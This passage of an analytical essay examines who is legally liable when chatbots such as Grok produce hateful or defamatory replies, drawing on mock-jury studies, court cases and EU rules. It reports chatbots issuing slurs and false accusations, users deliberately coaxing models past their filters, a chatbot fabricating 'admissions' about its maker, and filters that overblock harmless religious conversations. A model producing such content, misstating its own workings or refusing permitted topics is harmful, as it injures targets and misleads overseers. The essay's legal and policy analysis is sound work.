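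If the AI's share is *a* and the customer's is *v*, proportional rescaling turns the customer's share into *v* / (1 − *a*). This exceeds 50% when *v* is more than (1 − *a*) / 2. With 30% on the AI, the customer recovers nothing in the 25 states if the juror originally gave them more than 35% of the blame. Where damages are only reduced, the customer receives $17,143 less under this rescaling than if the AI's share went to the companies.

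### Whether jurors aim for a payout

A juror who knew about the bar could lower the customer's share to 50% to prevent this. In the third phase, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether jurors make such adjustments. A third of participants learned only rules under which payouts change gradually. The rest each learned one of four rules with a threshold. One rule denies damages to a victim who has any fault, and another denies them to a victim who has at least 50% of it. The other two can make one defendant pay the other's share as well, one if that defendant has any fault and the other only if it has at least 51%.

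Few participants moved across a threshold. Among those who had learned a rule with a threshold, 10 of 258 answers crossed it (3.9%), compared with 3 of 131 in the other group (2.3%). Nine of the ten crossings favoured the victim. No single rule had a clear effect, but with all four rules combined, a finding on the victim's side of the threshold became 3.9 percentage points more likely (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6).

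These figures include many jurors who already favored the victim and so had no reason to change their answers. A more informative comparison uses only the 27 answers in which jurors gave the victim 50% to 70% of the blame before learning of the 50% bar. Three of those later dropped below 50%, including one that went from 50% to 49% with essentially the same explanation. So perhaps one in nine jurors near the bar would adjust, but 27 answers are too few for a reliable estimate.

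Jurors seemed even less inclined to blame the deployer just so that it would pay. In 58 answers, the juror assigned the deployer no fault and then learned that even 1% could make it liable for the user's share too. The juror then gave it some fault in only two of the 58. But jurors didn't know whether the user could afford to pay, so they had no particular reason to involve the deployer. The survey also reminded them of their earlier answers, which probably discouraged changes.

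None of the jurors who explained a crossing mentioned the rule or what the victim would receive. One raised the deployer's share from 10% to 51% after assuming the company had promised to keep the manuscript safe, which the story didn't say. Such jurors may have hidden their reasons or sincerely changed their minds. The researchers also paid a bonus for the most persuasive explanations, and jurors might not have thought "I wanted the victim to be paid" was persuasive.

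*The Effect of Lifting the Blindfold From Civil Juries* (Leibman, Bennett and Fetter, 1998) found a larger effect among jurors who deliberated. In the study, 489 students watched a four-hour video of a simulated trial and then deliberated in 84 juries. The case involved a teenage driver who had suffered severe brain damage in a collision with a food company's truck. Juries that knew the driver would receive nothing if she was more than 50% at fault gave the defendants 44.0% of the fault on average, compared with 34.4% among juries that didn't know.

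The extra fault went to the company, whose share rose from 16.3% to 29.3%. The share given to the other defendant, the state of Indiana, fell slightly. When the researchers asked the informed jurors, 38% agreed that the bar had influenced them. Yet the informed juries that awarded money tended to award less, so the average payout across all juries hardly changed.

Real verdicts show the same pattern. *Jury Nullification in Modified Comparative Negligence Regimes* (Best and Donohue, 2012) compared 823 jury findings from negligence trials in 2001 and 2005. Juries assigned the victim more than 50% of the blame in 21.9% of cases where doing so only reduced damages, but in 7.6% of cases where it ruled out damages entirely.

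Some of that gap must come from victims who expected to lose and never went to trial. Best and Donohue reply that this can't explain why findings between 40% and 50% were more common in states with a bar (40.4% of cases, compared with 28.1%). But it explains part of the difference, because if cases above 50% disappear, every other group becomes a larger share of what remains. This alone would raise the 28.1% to about 33%. The remaining seven points are hard to explain unless some juries adjusted their findings.

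The experiment by Nguyen and colleagues may therefore underestimate what a real jury would do. A jury that pities the victim can discuss the bar before settling on percentages, while their participants had already committed themselves twice.

### Innocent targets and users without money

Nguyen and colleagues wrote mock lawsuits in which the victim had made a mistake, to test rules about victims' fault. The target of a hateful reply has often done nothing wrong. Proportional rescaling can't hurt such a target, whose share of the fault stays at zero, but fault that moves to the user can.

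Suppose a troll with no money gets a chatbot to abuse a named person, who sues the troll and the chatbot's company for $100,000. A juror assigns 40% of the fault to the troll, 30% to the company and 30% to the chatbot. If the company takes over the chatbot's share, it owes $60,000. If that share is instead divided between the troll and the company in proportion to their own shares, the troll has 57.1% of the fault and the company 42.9%. Where each defendant pays only its own share, the victim then collects $42,857 from the company and probably nothing from the troll.

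Jurors might assign the troll an even larger share of the blame because he acted on purpose. The experiment didn't test this, since all four lawsuits concerned unintentional harm.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend joint and several liability for companies and users who deploy or use generative AI carelessly. Under this rule, a victim can collect the full award from either defendant, so the company would have to cover the troll's share if the troll couldn't pay. The rule wouldn't help the customer who goaded the shop's chatbot, because the customer's own share of the fault had grown.

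## How the law assigns responsibility for a chatbot's words, and how it could

A jury can divide fault only if someone has a legal claim, and hateful content often doesn't give anyone a claim. In the United States, the First Amendment protects most hateful speech. The exceptions include threats, incitement to imminent violence and many false statements about identifiable people, but usually not slurs against a whole religion. A believer can't sue for defamation of the religion, because a defamatory statement has to be about the person suing.

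Product liability does little to fill this gap, since it mostly covers injury, damaged property and, in the European Union, lost data. The customer insulted by the online shop's chatbot might do better with a discrimination claim, because many American states forbid shops to treat customers worse for their religion. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's overview, *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), mentions a California ruling that let people sue Facebook because its advertising algorithms had allegedly made discriminatory decisions of their own. A customer denied a refund because of religion would therefore have a fairly ordinary case, but one who was insulted and still got the refund would have a much weaker one.

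European law covers more. An EU decision of 2008 requires member states to punish public incitement to hatred against racial, ethnic and religious groups, and Germany and France also punish Holocaust denial. Prosecutors in Paris could therefore take up Grok's claim about the gas chambers at Auschwitz. But these offences generally require intent, which the companies behind Tay and Luda seem to have lacked. Criminal law fits the 4chan bot, whose maker knew what it would write, much better than it fits a chatbot that malfunctions. The EU deals with malfunctions more through its platform law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires very large services to reduce the risk of spreading illegal content, whether or not they mean to.

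### Section 230 and text that no user wrote

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects American websites from most claims over what their users post. Its central rule, quoted in the magazine Reason, stops courts from treating a service as the publisher of information "provided by another information content provider". If someone defames a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the author but not Meta.

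A chatbot's reply has no such author. Under the Act, anyone even partly responsible for creating a text counts as its provider. A developer that trained the language model seems to meet that test, as does a deployer whose system prompt shaped the reply. Either can argue that the reply only recombines what other people wrote, or that the user drew it out. Volokh and Bambauer argue in *Can AI Libel You?* that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content, and Reason reports that one of the law's co-authors agrees.

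Companies apparently doubt the defence too. An expert told Fortune (2025) that Character.AI did not use it when a mother sued over her son's suicide. Google did not rely on it in November 2025 when asking a Delaware court to dismiss a defamation case. In 2023 Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill to explicitly exclude generative AI from the law's protection, but Congress did not pass it.

Courts have mostly ruled on related questions. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, a federal court in California held in 2024 that X kept its protection when it used generative AI to moderate posts. The same court found that Meta might lose its protection when AI tools revise advertisements. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter explain that under the latest of these rulings, from March 2026, advertisements from Meta's AI tools could count as Meta's own creations. By this logic, a company is protected when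 its AI removes a user's slur but may be liable when its AI writes one. A more direct test may come from a lawsuit against xAI by three teenagers in Tennessee over sexual images that Grok made from their photos (Miller, 2026, *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*).

A separate company that merely hosts a hateful bot has a better defence under Section 230, since another company provided the text. That defence is now somewhat less useful in the western states, because Judge Jacqueline Nguyen's opinion for a federal appeals court in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) denies companies an immediate appeal when a trial judge rejects it. The technology blog Techdirt objects that Section 230's main benefit was to end weak cases at the start. After the ruling, more victims' cases may reach the stage where a company must hand over internal records.

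### Whom courts have held responsible

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ruled on a discount that the airline's chatbot had wrongly promised a passenger. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded the passenger about 812 Canadian dollars. The decision held the company that deployed the chatbot liable, but it does not bind other courts.

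A German court has applied similar reasoning to Grok. In August 2025 the @grok account on X listed Campact, a campaign group, among organisations that it said depended on state funding. Campact denied receiving any. Hamburg's regional court issued an interim order against repeating the claim, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach (LG Hamburg, 2025). The order does not name the defendant, but *Campact v. XAI*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, identifies it as xAI. The court held that an account's operator is responsible for what its AI posts there, because presenting the statements on the account makes them the operator's own.

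LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, explained in more detail why it held Google directly responsible for its AI-written search summaries. The summaries had linked a publishing house to subscription fraud, although none of the websites they cited made that connection. The court reasoned that only Google could influence the AI and its algorithms, and that the publisher could not sue the websites' authors, who had never made the accusation. It added that if Google were answerable only for obvious violations, victims of less obvious ones would have no effective remedy. In effect, the judges found a responsibility gap of the kind Matthias described and closed it by holding the party with control responsible.

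Both German courts ordered a company to stop. German law doesn't require proof of carelessness for such an order, though it normally does for damages. Carelessness was central in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), in which ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI. According to the ABA Journal, she relied on OpenAI's warnings about inaccuracy, on an expert's opinion that the company led the industry in reducing errors, and on the lack of actual damage to Walters. In the judgment, quoted at length in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025) on Eric Goldman's blog, she adds that a developer isn't negligent merely because it knows its model can make mistakes.

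German and American judges disagreed about whether warnings protect a company. Google argued in Munich that users know they should check AI answers against the links, and the court replied that a chance to check does not excuse a false statement. Walters lost partly because OpenAI had told users that ChatGPT could be wrong. The American argument is weaker for hateful content, because a warning about accuracy gives readers a reason to doubt that a man embezzled money but doesn't make a slur less insulting.

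A company's legal position also gets worse once someone has complained. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck says he told Google in 2023 that its chatbot was linking him to a white supremacist, and that its AI later invented sexual assaults and a criminal record for him. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Judge Adams let his case continue. As a public figure, Starbuck must prove "actual malice", meaning that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. His notices to Google may help him prove it. The decision settles little else, because the standard for a complaint at this stage is very low in Delaware and Google had assumed, for the sake of argument, that AI output can be defamatory.

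*Garcia v. Character Technologies* tested product liability instead. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had talked at length with Character.AI's chatbots, killed himself. The Center for Humane Technology's *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability* notes that in 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed against the company, its two founders and Google. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the case (JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) gives the terms). The ruling therefore remains one trial judge's view at an early stage of the case.

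That view would give the target of a slur only limited help. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, but not where they concerned the ideas it expressed. A complaint about hateful text is mainly about what the text expresses. A plaintiff could try to challenge a design choice instead, such as the instruction for Grok to match the tone of the post it was answering.

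### Regulators and new statutes

Articles 34 and 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act require X to assess and reduce the risks of its service. In September 2025, the European Commission asked X for information about Grok, including its antisemitic posts, according to IT-Online. The Commission opened a formal investigation on 26 January 2026. It is investigating whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, according to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

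By early December 2026 the Commission had not decided, and the EU had not yet penalised anyone for what Grok wrote. The €120 million fine that the Commission imposed on X a year earlier, which press coverage often mentions alongside Grok, was for other matters, such as misleading blue checkmarks (Pingen (2026), *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). X is challenging that fine with the support of the US Justice Department (Cook and Chan (2026), *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

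The DSA was written for platforms, which makes it harder to apply to chatbots. X left Grok out of its risk reports, but Vergnolle argues that X had to include it, either as part of X or as a related system. A chatbot with its own app and no social network might have escaped these duties. The Commission has since closed part of that gap by designating ChatGPT as a very large service, according to Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards*.

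National courts have moved faster, but in cases about images. In March 2026 an Amsterdam court ordered xAI to stop Grok from undressing people in pictures without their consent, according to MEXC's *Dutch court rules vs Grok over AI-generated ‘undressing’ images* (2026). In Britain the member of parliament Jess Asato is suing xAI for damages over sexual deepfakes of her, as Çıtak describes in *UK lawmaker sues xAI over explicit Grok-generated deepfakes*. Both cases have identifiable victims, which a slur against a group lacks.

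Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, which began as a bill called AB 316 and took effect in January 2026, stops defendants from blaming the machine. It applies to those that developed, modified or used an AI system, so neither a developer nor a deployer could make Air Canada's argument in California. But it only removes a defence, so someone who had no claim against the company before AB 316 still has none. A federal appeals court took a similar line on computer crime in August 2026. Techdirt explains that the court held that under the federal hacking law a person, not an AI agent, does the "accessing". The blog adds that it can be hard to work out which person.

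The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and AI developers as manufacturers, and also covers importers and companies that substantially modify a product. Victims need to prove that the product was defective, but not that anyone was careless. They can claim only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost data. Someone who became clinically depressed because of months of chatbot abuse could therefore perhaps claim, but not someone who felt humiliated by one reply.

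A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped victims who sue for negligence by letting courts presume that a company's breach of certain duties caused the AI's output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so such claims still depend on each country's law.

| Rule or ruling | Party it reaches | What it offers against hateful content |
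|---|---|---|
| European hate speech offences | Anyone who acts with intention | Punishment, rarely for a malfunction |
| Section 230 | Protects hosts; probably not the developer or deployer of the chatbot | No claim, only the likely loss of a defence |
| *Moffatt* | Deployer | Little: it concerned false advice |
| *Walters* and *Starbuck* | Developer, if careless or, towards public figures, reckless | Damages for false statements about a named person |
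| *Garcia* | Developer, its founders and a business partner | Little: it concerned a death and the app's design |
| Hamburg order | Operator of the account | An order to stop false statements about a named party |
| Munich judgment | Provider of the AI | The same; it also covers some unlawful opinions |
| DSA | Very large platforms and chatbots | Fines for ignoring the risk of illegal content |
| AB 316 | Developer, modifier or deployer | No claim, only the loss of a defence |
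| Product Liability Directive | Developer, importer or substantial modifier | Damages if the content causes injury |

### Making the owner pay first

A legislature that wanted to compensate people for hateful chatbot replies would first have to create a right to sue, perhaps limited to attacks on an identifiable person, and then decide who pays. Under the simplest design, the victim could sue only the chatbot's owner, which would pay in full and recover part of the money from its suppliers.

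The shop is the owner of its chatbot, and most people in YouGov's survey would probably name the shop too. The customer doesn't need to know who trained the language model or wrote the system prompt. The payout also doesn't depend on how a jury splits the fault between two companies. Mock jurors who saw the facts the same way split it very differently.

If each of the 12 hateful replies in the earlier example of bad data and bad instructions cost $1,000, the shop would pay $12,000 and recover $5,500 from the developer under the shares calculated there. If the court counted the two employees who wrote and approved the instructions as separate causes, the shop would recover only $4,000. The court would therefore have to count each company as one cause, however many of its employees were involved.

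Recovery is also the weakest part of this design. Developers write the contracts, and a small shop usually has to accept their terms. If those terms rule out recovery, a developer that could have protected thousands of shops' customers pays nothing. A law could forbid such terms, but a shop that downloaded an open model for free might still have no supplier worth suing. Shops would then have a reason to avoid open models and buy from a few large developers.

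The owner may also have no money. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) mentions a plan by Delaware officials to give corporate personhood to firms that run autonomously. If such a firm owned a chatbot and little else, victims who won in court would not be paid. Participants in the study by Lima and colleagues opposed letting machines own assets, but victims would be worse off if an AI-run firm had none. The obvious remedy would be to require such firms to carry insurance.

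### Negligence or strict liability

Under a negligence rule, each party pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. This is close to how the path model treats unintended harm. The rule also gives the developer and the shop each a reason to test what they control. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm even if it was careful.

Negligence and strict liability differ most when prevention is expensive. Suppose a filter would stop the shop's chatbot from producing ten hateful replies a year, each doing $500 of harm, for a total of $5,000. A common test of negligence compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, so the shop is negligent if it goes without a $3,000 filter but not if it goes without an $8,000 one. In the second case, the insulted customers bear the $5,000 loss themselves. Under strict liability, the shop would compensate them rather than buy the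 $8,000 filter, because that costs less. If the chatbot earned the shop only $4,000 a year, the shop would do better to switch it off.

Negligence is hard for a victim to prove, because the victim sees one reply while the company holds the test results. A company can also pass a test by luck, as the audit by Steel and colleagues showed. Where two companies are involved, the victim may be unable to show that either was careless. The developer can show that it tested the model without the shop's instructions, and the shop can show that it relied on a well-tested model. If neither had a duty to test the model with those instructions, neither was negligent, although either could have found the fault.

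Strict liability avoids these problems, but it gives companies a reason to block too much. Suppose a cheaper filter costs $1,000 to run and prevents the same $5,000 of harm, but also blocks harmless conversations, such as ones about religious holidays. Those conversations are worth $2,000 to the shop in sales and $8,000 to its customers. The filter costs the shop $3,000 in total, less than the $5,000 it would owe in damages, so the shop installs it. Together, the shop and its customers lose $11,000 to prevent $5,000 of harm. A court applying negligence could at least decide that leaving out the filter was reasonable. Meta AI's filter suggests that such overblocking is a real possibility.

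In the United States, the Constitution also limits liability without fault. The Supreme Court has ruled it out for many false statements, even damaging ones about private people. Imposing it for insults that a person could lawfully utter would presumably be at least as hard. But the judge in *Garcia* was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that a chatbot's output is speech, so companies can't yet count on this protection.

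Open models make strict liability for developers even harder to defend. EleutherAI had no part in turning GPT-J into the 4chan bot. If it had to pay for harm from whatever strangers built with its model, it could avoid that liability only by not publishing. The Product Liability Directive partly addresses this by exempting free and open-source software supplied outside a business and by treating a company that substantially modifies a product as its manufacturer. This leaves victims with little recourse when the modifier is anonymous, but holding the original developer liable would make it pay for decisions it couldn't control.

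### Presuming fault when a company withholds its logs

xAI could test which instructions had caused Grok's praise of Hitler, and its critics could not. A rule about evidence could reduce this advantage without making companies pay for harm they could not have prevented:

1. The victim shows the court the hateful reply and evidence of the harm.
2. The court orders the company to disclose the relevant records: the instructions in force at the time, the version of the model, any retrieved text, the filter's decision and the tests before release.
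3. If the company has no records or refuses to disclose them, the court presumes that it was at fault. The company can still try to prove that it wasn't.

The Product Liability Directive contains a version of this rule. It lets courts presume a defect if a company fails to disclose evidence. The directive does not cover a hateful reply that causes no injury. Regulators can also order a company to keep records. VOI's *EU Orders X to Keep Grok-Related Documents Until End of 2026* describes one such order.

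Without access to Google's logs, Starbuck relied on the chatbot's own answers in his case against the company. He alleges that it produced answers saying it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and that Google had deliberately engineered its bias. Google replied that his own complaint depends on the chatbot being unreliable. Judge Adams called the theory of engineered bias sensational but refused to discard it before the parties had exchanged evidence. Because a chatbot can make up an admission just as it can make up other false claims, its answers are poor evidence of how Google built it, and Google's training records and usage logs would be much better.

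Privacy is the most serious objection. If companies lose a case whenever they lack a record, they will want to store every conversation, including ones about people's health or religion. The law could limit the duty by requiring companies to keep old versions of their instructions and test results for years, but to keep a conversation only if somebody complains about it. A reply that nobody reported in time would then be hard to investigate. Small deployers and people who run open models on their own computers may keep no logs, and it would be harsh to presume they were all careless. The presumption makes most sense for companies that already record this information.

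Logs also can't establish what duty a company had to its users. They can show that an instruction to be playful led a chatbot to produce a slur, but a court would still have to decide whether a reasonable company would have foreseen that.

### Making users pay for deliberate provocation

The fifth design makes users liable if they deliberately coax a chatbot into attacking someone and then publish the result or send it to the victim. This fits the path model's prediction of heavy blame for such users. Liability would also deter some hostile users whom no company can identify in advance.

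The question is whether the user's liability should reduce the company's. An argument in Reason would spare developers when users deliberately defeat their safeguards. That seems fair if the safeguards were good. People Anthropic invited to attack one of its filters found no general way around it in thousands of hours, and a company with a filter that strong has done about as much as anyone can ask. But in the audit by Steel and colleagues, the same attacks succeeded far more often against some products than against others. A court could therefore consider how difficult the attack was, holding the user mainly responsible for a slur that took weeks of expert work to produce, but also holding the company responsible for one that took a single rude message.

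Foreseeability is also a reason to hold developers responsible for hateful content. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI, which is being sued over a mass shooting at Florida State University, argues that it could not have known what the attacker planned. A developer can't make that argument about hateful prompts in general, because it knows from experience that some users will send them.

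The main danger of user liability is that it would catch people who provoke chatbots for good reasons. Researchers and journalists have exposed many failures this way, and they usually publish what they find. A law would need an exception for testing that also covers ordinary users who post screenshots to complain. Companies would also gain a reason to call their users attackers, as X and xAI already did when Canada's privacy regulator investigated them. As with Tay, the users may be numerous, anonymous or without money, so victims who could sue only them would often receive nothing.

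### Accountability outside court

Much hateful content is lawful, so many incidents will never reach a judge. Companies, customers and regulators can still expect certain things of whoever runs a chatbot.

One such expectation is that a named officer should be responsible for what the chatbot writes, much as Thompson wanted organisations to name overseers in advance. Plaintiffs have started naming individuals without waiting for companies to do so. Florida sued OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, along with the company, and Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects other plaintiffs to use the complaint as a model. The Munich judgment provides for detaining Google's managers for up to six months if the company disobeys.

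An officer without power, however, would only be a convenient person to fire. The head of a safety team as small as xAI's reportedly was may see a problem but be unable to delay a release. A company should therefore give the officer authority to stop a release, and record any decision to overrule them. If the chatbot later produces a hateful reply, outsiders could then tell whether the officer missed the problem or the owner ignored a warning.

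Companies could also publish every change to their chatbots' instructions. xAI already published some of Grok's, but it said the harmful ones went live by accident, so a published file can differ from the one in use. A useful log would be generated automatically from the live system and show when each change was made. The log might help some users find weaknesses, which is a reason to leave out the details of filters but not to hide an instruction to offend people.

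Companies are unlikely to publish their chatbots' instructions without pressure. In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, a discriminatory explanation greatly increased the blame on an AI's developer, so a company that publishes an embarrassing instruction should expect more criticism than one that keeps it secret. California requires AI developers to post a summary of their training datasets. xAI argued that the law violates its right to free speech, but a federal judge refused to suspend it because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win, The American Bazaar reports.

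Incident reports are a third place to record what people did. The OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026), a partly machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, mentions the chatbot's operator in its title. But its explanation describes an AI system whose outputs caused harm, and its summary attributes the false claim to Grok without mentioning xAI, the company the court ordered to stop. A better entry on the antisemitic posts of July 2025 might read: "xAI updated Grok's instructions on 7 July. Grok's account then posted hateful replies for 16 hours. xAI says it had restored old instructions by mistake."

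The experiment by Hou and colleagues suggests that such rewording won't much change whom readers hold responsible. But other companies can learn from the longer entry that they should test live instructions after every update, while "Grok praised Hitler" gives them nothing to check. Reports should also separate established facts from the company's explanations, since xAI and Musk offered several within a few days.

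### Whether the law should follow public blame

The law has good reasons to pay attention to public blame. Jurors apply it, and real juries seem to adjust their findings when a rule leads to a result they think unfair. People also notice facts that matter, such as a company's bad reasons or an employee's carelessness. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, wants American courts to hold AI companies responsible, and most respondents in the polls on liability agree.

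But public blame is too unstable a basis for deciding how much each party pays. The developer's share of blame falls when a researcher lists another party to blame, and reporters may repeat whichever explanation the company offers first. Many people also want to punish the machine, which can't pay anyone. If courts acted on that wish by holding the chatbot itself liable, as Air Canada suggested to the tribunal, they would protect the company that ran it.

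The law already makes some people pay for harm that wasn't their fault. An employer usually has to pay for harm that an employee does at work, even if the employer chose and supervised the employee carefully. Few people think this reflects badly on the employer's character. Kiener's lorry driver likewise owes the parents an answer without deserving blame. A court could treat chatbots the same way. The company best able to prevent or insure against the harm would pay compensation, and only parties that intended the harm or ignored a known risk would be punished.

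This would sometimes disappoint the public. A developer might have to pay damages for hateful content that a troll got the chatbot to produce, while the troll, whom people despise more, pays little because he has no money. A famous owner might escape punishment because the records showed an honest mistake. The court would then need to explain its decision in a way people can check, and without the company's logs it would have little evidence to show them.
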